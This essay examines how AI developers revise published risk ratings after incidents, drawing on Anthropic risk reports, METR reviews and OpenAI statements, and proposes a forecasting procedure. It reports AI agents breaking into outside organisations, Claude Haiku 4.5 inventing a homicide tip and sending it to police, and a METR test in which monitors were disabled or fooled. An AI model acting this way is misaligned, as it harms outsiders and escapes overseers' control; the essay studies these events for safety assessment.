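None of these scores helps if people answered a different question from the one the developer thinks it asked. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP, reported in November 2025 that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what percentage of the panel's members would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best match among three scenarios. After criticism, the institute changed the wording, and its *Introducing LEAP* now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

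The two statements sound alike, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, shows that their numbers can differ widely. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it otherwise. The expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. That is the best answer if the organiser scores squared error, while 20% is best under absolute error. Conversely, with the same assumptions about the panel, an expert who expects 23% of it to choose "rapid" must think that rapid progress has only about a 4% chance.

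Nobody knows how many respondents noticed the distinction, and at least one superforecaster admitted missing it. The institute defended the design because it can count votes in 2030, whereas people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. It also pointed out that its main findings did not depend on this question, and titotal accepts that. An organiser needs a question it can score, but it also needs to know what people believe, and it can get both by asking two questions. Titotal recommends asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then asking how the panel will vote.

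An AI developer can easily make the same mistake with incidents. Suppose it asks staff how likely the safety team is to record an incident next quarter. They believe that there is a 10% chance of an incident and that the team would detect and record it 60% of the time, so they correctly answer 6%. If the developer then tells its board that staff see a 6% chance of an incident, it understates their estimate by two-fifths, even though they answered honestly.

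## How have AI developers revised their risk ratings after incidents, and what should the procedure be?

Anthropic has left the clearest record of how a published risk rating changes after incidents. Since October 2025, it has rated at least five times the risk that its own models will help cause a catastrophe without anyone instructing them to do harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls this category sabotage in its February edition, where it covers a model that uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The August edition calls it "Misalignment in high-stakes settings".

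| Date | Document | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Trial report on models from summer 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | First Risk Report | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Assessment of Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Second Risk Report | "Low" |
| November 2026 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | "Low" |

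The first rating comes from Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The newsletter itbb, in *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, quotes the April one, and thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, discusses the November one. (A system card is the technical report that a developer publishes with a new model.)

Anthropic published the August rating on the 14th, two weeks after it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. It attributed the higher rating to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

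Second-hand accounts have misreported these ratings. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), a database entry written by AI, states that Anthropic raised a rating for cybersecurity risk. Anthropic's report has no such category, and the rating it raised because of the cybersecurity incidents was for misalignment. In February, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) changed "very low but not negligible" to "low, but not negligible", which makes the August rating of "low" look like no change.

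### Can a rating rise on uncertainty alone?

The Next Web concludes that Anthropic raised the rating because of uncertainty, not new evidence. This can be reconciled with Bayes' rule, under which only evidence should move a forecast.

In the earlier example, a safety analysis puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.01%, but the risk is 2% if the analysis is wrong. A developer that is 90% confident in the analysis should put the overall risk at about 0.21%. If several incidents then reduce its confidence to 80%, the overall risk becomes 0.8 × 0.01% + 0.2 × 2%, or about 0.41%. Because the analysis is still probably right, the developer could truthfully write that its arguments likely still support the lower rating, even though the overall risk has nearly doubled.

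The incidents were evidence about how reliable the arguments are. Anthropic's case relies partly on its experience with earlier models and on its alignment tests, but the company failed to notice the break-ins for months, which is a reason to trust such a case less.

Extra uncertainty raises a forecast in this way only because a small probability has much more room to rise than to fall. If a developer forecast 50% and its range widened from 40–60% to 20–80%, the average could easily stay at 50%.

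A one-word rating can't show whether a developer changed its estimate of the risk or became less certain of it. Anthropic used a better format in February, when it rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". If it had done the same for misalignment in August, readers would have known whether its central estimate had moved. Choosing the more cautious word was reasonable, but if the next report returns the rating to "very low", readers won't know whether the models became safer or Anthropic only became more confident.

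Renaming the category adds another ambiguity. "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" sounds broader than sabotage within an organisation, and a broader category should have a higher risk even if nothing else changes. A developer that redefines a category should publish a rating under the old definition as well as the new one.

People also disagree about what the incidents were evidence of. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, says AI safety researchers largely saw a failure of alignment, while security practitioners saw companies neglecting basic precautions. The essay takes a middle position and argues that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. This disagreement matters less for the rise in Anthropic's rating than for any later fall, because bad news about either the models or the safeguards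 should raise the rating. Verified repairs would justify lowering it again if the main fault was in the safeguards, but if it was in the models, Anthropic would need evidence that newer ones behave better.

### A gap that lasted eleven months

Anthropic's rating for non-novel chemical and biological weapons also worsened, from "very low but not negligible" in February. This category covers individuals or small groups with limited resources who use a model to obtain such weapons. One of the main safeguards is a set of classifiers, which screen conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in the classifiers for eleven months. The Next Web reports that 133 million contractpr conversations ran without them. It also describes an access path, open for several weeks,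 through which Mythos Preview ran without the blocking classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic contained this within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took model weights or customer data.

The commentary calls the change in rating a "retroactive downgrade". The risk had been higher than Anthropic thought for most of a year and didn't rise in August, so the earlier rating was probably too favourable when it was published. In such a case, a developer should correct its old ratings. Otherwise, a chart of them will show a sudden deterioration that never happened.

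Anthropic also inferred that other unknown problems were now more likely. A hypothetical example shows why this is sound. Suppose that good internal checks find half of all existing gaps each month, while poor checks find a tenth. The chance that a gap is missed for ten months and found in the eleventh is 0.5¹¹, or 0.05%, with good checks and 0.9¹⁰ × 0.1, or 3.5%, with poor ones. The likelihood ratio is about 71, which raises the probability that the checks are poor from a prior of 10% to 89%.

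A typical gap lasts two months with good checks and ten months with poor ones. If one new gap opens each year, the expected number of undiscovered gaps at any moment is 0.17 with good checks and 0.83 with poor ones. The developer's overall estimate of this number therefore rises from 0.23 to 0.76, even though it has just closed one gap.

In October, Anthropic reported further unwanted actions by its models on real websites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a tip about an unsolved homicide and sent it to the police through a web form, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes* (2026). Anthropic said the police system had classed the message as spam and all the cases had limited impact. These reports are consistent with the inference that more problems remained undiscovered, but Anthropic was also searching harder by then.

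### What METR accepted and disputed

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times, with very different levels of access. Its most critical review concerned automated R&D, the danger that AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power or creates further AI risks. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" in February, based mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating.

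By August the rating was "low", and Anthropic said it was less confident in that rating than before because its best task-based tests no longer registered improvements in the models, according to a news report on Webull. The commentary on the August report says that the rating "stays" at "low", but the February table lists it as "very low". Anthropic may have revised the rating in between, since METR (2026) wrote in May that it expected Anthropic to update the public version of the February report.

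In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's August misalignment rating on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarises the review as questioning the report's methodology but affirming that the risk is low. This agreement only weakly supports the rating, because the reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they would probably have overlooked anything Anthropic had overlooked. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic's comments.

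METR had much better access for its November review of the automated R&D section, including a private version of the report and extensive other data. It agreed that the risk was low but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that thezvi quotes, writing that Anthropic seems to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", judging from METR's report and Anthropic's policy.

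A developer can cross a warning threshold while the risk is low, because the threshold is meant to give notice before the risk becomes high. The dispute is whether the extra duties attached to the threshold should have begun. Anthropic had also updated its policy's threshold for automated AI R&D since the February report, which makes it harder to tell whether the models or the standard had changed.

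The argument continued when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. Thezvi tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk was still low but rejects Anthropic's decision that the model did not meet the automated R&D threshold. Anthropic made that decision only days after METR had estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration. In Anthropic's defence, the estimate was for a later internal model, though thezvi considers the two reasonably close in ability. His more general complaint, which is harder to answer, is that Anthropic gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up a little with each model, and Anthropic then decides whether they are high enough. On biological risk, he asks what result would have crossed the threshold. A developer that can't answer this before running a test can interpret almost any result as acceptable.

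### OpenAI's capability levels

OpenAI classifies models by capability, while Anthropic rates the risk that remains after safeguards. On 7 August 2026, less than three weeks after tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", its highest level of cyber capability. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level. Because these statements concerned a new model, they don't show how much OpenAI changed its forecasts for the old ones.

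The two systems can easily give opposite impressions. A "Critical" model on an isolated computer might pose less danger than a weaker model that millions of people use without safeguards. "Cannot rule out" could also mean a probability of 2% or 60%, which makes it too vague to be useful as a forecast. It can still serve as a trigger for stricter controls, since a 2% chance may be enough to justify them.

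OpenAI has also called for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case lists the claims its conclusion depends on, so developers can trace an incident to the claim it undermines. Anthropic's misalignment assessment already has much of this structure, with eight numbered claims. The seventh is that its "threat modeling is sufficient", and any failure that nobody anticipated is evidence against that claim.

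Any such argument is "only as sound as the eval behind it", as Anthropic says of safety claims in a line quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes one attempt to check tests against real use. Models that reasoned a lot about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. But models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in real use. The test was therefore more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often a model would misbehave, and a risk rating requires that estimate.

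### Nobody can check a verbal rating

If no catastrophe happens next year, "very low" and "low" will both look right. If one does happen, Anthropic could say that it had never claimed the risk was zero. A verbal rating can also stay the same when the risk changes. In April, Anthropic wrote that the risk was higher than for previous models but kept the rating at "very low", so readers could not tell whether the risk had risen by a tenth or tripled.

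Verbal ratings become even harder to interpret when an argument combines them. Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. It cites four lines of evidence, which individually make such misalignment "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "unlikely". Suppose that each line of evidence starts from even odds, that "unlikely" means 20% and that "somewhat unlikely" means 40%. The likelihood ratios are then 1/4, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/4. If the four are independent, their product is 1/36, and the probability of such misalignment is 2.7%. If the two strongest overlap completely, only one of them counts and the probability is 10%, though either figure might be called "very unlikely".

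Anthropic then considers it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from such misalignment. If that means 60%, the remaining risk is up to 1.1% in the first case and 4% in the second. Many people would hesitate to call a 4% chance of catastrophe low. Anthropic may have meant much smaller numbers, but readers can't tell, and different members of its staff may have meant different numbers.

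Numerical forecasts would fix most of these problems. A developer can combine them, compare them with the cost of a safeguard, and later score them against outcomes. Numbers also make small changes visible, which is useful because most revisions should be small.

### False precision

The main objection to a figure like 0.21% is that it implies knowledge nobody has. The inputs are guesses, the models are crude, and the decimal places will impress people who don't read the caveats. A company may also worry that a journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer will quote the figure without the caveats.

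A developer that decides a model is safe enough to release has implicitly judged the risk to be below some level. Calling the risk "low" without giving a number prevents others from examining that judgement. The developer can avoid false precision by publishing a range, such as 0.05% to 1%, and explaining why it is that wide.

Ranges can also be scored if the outcome will be observed. Suppose forecasters give an 80% range for the number of unauthorised access attempts next quarter, with a 10% chance that the number falls below the range and a 10% chance that it falls above. The interval score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome misses it. Lower scores are better, and the score is proper.

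| Range | Score if there are 5 attempts | Score if there are 7 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 to 5 | 1 | 1 + 10 × 2 = 21 |

The narrow range scores better if it contains the outcome and much worse if it doesn't, so forecasters can't protect their scores by making every range very wide. A developer should also check how many outcomes fall inside their ranges. Of 20 independent 80% ranges, about 16 should contain the outcome. If only 12 do, the ranges are probably too narrow, since a calibrated forecaster would get 12 or fewer only about 3% of the time.

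This doesn't work for a range on the probability of a catastrophe, because nobody observes that probability. A developer can still show that its ranges for incident counts, monitor performance and test results have been reliable. That is some reason to take its other ranges seriously, but skill on such questions may not carry over to the probability of a catastrophe (see the previous section).

A developer that wants to keep verbal ratings for the public can define them as probability ranges, such as "very low" for below 0.1% a year and "low" for 0.1% to 1%. It should also publish the number, because otherwise readers would mistake a rise from 0.09% to 0.11% for a large change and miss a rise from 0.11% to 0.9%.

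### A procedure for the weeks after an incident

The methods in the earlier sections fit into a sequence that a developer could complete alongside the technical investigation. The deadlines are suggestions.

1. Before any incident, keep a dated file of forecasts. Each entry needs an exact event, an end date and the exposure it assumes. If an incident happens and there is no forecast on file, ask people who haven't yet heard the details, and mark the result as reconstructed.
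2. Within three days, collect private estimates. Each person writes down how likely the incident was if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, then gives a new forecast and the main reason for it. The people who responded to the incident form a separate group.
3. Within a week, let the panel discuss the evidence and estimate again, then issue a provisional forecast with a range and a date on which it expires.
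4. When the investigation ends, return to the forecast on file and apply all the evidence to it at once, so that nothing counts twice.
5. Log the reasons for the change, with a separate entry for each.
6. When the end date arrives, score the original, provisional and revised forecasts.

Suppose a developer's file gives a 10% chance that its agents will break into another organisation's systems before the end of March. They do so in September, so the panel must now forecast a second break-in by the same date. The file should already contain a forecast for a second break-in if a first occurs; suppose that was also 10%. Five panel members privately estimate 15%, 20%, 20%, 30% and 50%. The geometric mean of their odds gives about 26%, and discussion doesn't change it, so the developer issues a provisional forecast of 26% with a range from 15% to 50%. Two months later, investigators find that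 the monitors missed the break-in and that the model understood its target was real. The panel decides that the evidence as a whole has a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises the file's 10% forecast for a second break-in to 40%.

The log might split the factor of 6 into a factor of 3 for the model's behaviour and a factor of 2 for the failed monitors. If engineers then replace the monitors and test the new ones thoroughly, the developer knows to reconsider the factor of 2. The log should also distinguish between new evidence, a changed definition, the correction of an old mistake and a wider range around the same central estimate. Anthropic's revisions in August probably included at least three of these four, but readers have to work out which applied to each rating.

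A developer should also give every audience the same reasons for a revision. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because of the incidents, but it also wrote to Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Thezvi relays this from a list by the critic Nathan Calvin, who adds that Anthropic later walked the letter back. In the registration statement for its share offering, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warns investors that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. A shared log would make inconsistencies between such documents easier to notice.

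Outsiders should review the revised forecast, and it matters who chooses them. Anthropic has named the consultancy Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", with access comparable to an employee's. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. This review may catch errors in the reasoning, but Claude is one of the systems being assessed.

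No procedure will help much if employees expect to suffer for an unwelcome forecast. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in autumn 2026. In his resignation essay, quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argues that the companies aren't nearly careful enough and that the problem is their culture, which goes deeper than specific rules or laws. Keeping individual estimates private gives employees some protection. A developer could also check whether employees who forecast high risk still get promoted.

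### Acting before the forecast is ready

A developer doesn't need to finish any of this before it takes precautions. Suppose that halting the riskiest runs costs $500,000 a week and that another break-in would cost $100 million. Halting is worthwhile if it prevents a break-in that has more than a 0.5% chance of happening that week. The panel's lowest estimate was a 15% chance by the end of March, which is about 0.6% a week over six months. If nearly all of the risk comes from those runs, every panel member's forecast justifies the halt, and the developer can act while the panel debates the exact risk. Waiting for more forecasting is worthwhile only when the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even probability, and even then a short halt may cost less than a mistake.

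Both companies acted in this order in 2026. Anthropic announced security changes on 31 August while it was still analyzing the incidents, and it suspended certain evaluations and higher-risk training environments. In October, it restricted internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked. OpenAI said on 18 August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

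Restarting needs more evidence than stopping. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July after closing the holes it knew of, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. A month without incidents during a halt is almost no evidence about the model, because the model had little opportunity to cause one. The panel should therefore give two forecasts, one for a restart under the old conditions and one for a restart under the new ones. If the panel records only the second, someone may later read it as evidence that the precautions were unnecessary.

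### Which rules require a new assessment?

The EU Code of Practice comes closest to requiring this kind of revision. Developers that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model they place on the market, explaining why its risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The Code's examples include serious incidents and near misses involving the model or a similar one. It doesn't require a numerical forecast, and developers must judge for themselves whether an incident undermines their case. The duty covers models on the European market, so it may not apply to a model used only internally. In August, Anthropic had an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no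 plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The company says it will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public review by outsiders. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, not a set of commitments. The reporting cycle can also delay an update to the risk rating after an incident. The July incidents became public two weeks before a report was due. If they had become public two weeks after it, the old rating could have stood for nearly six months.

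A developer could close this gap with a rule that any serious incident or near miss starts the procedure above, whatever the date of the next report. Bad test results should start it too. METR (2026) reported in June that one of its researchers had spent weeks inside Anthropic acting in place of an AI model, and had disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so METR thought that current models would find it very hard to evade them. This test was direct evidence about one of the safeguards on which the misalignment rating depends, but a rule that covered only incidents would have missed it, because no agent had misbehaved and no outsider was affected.
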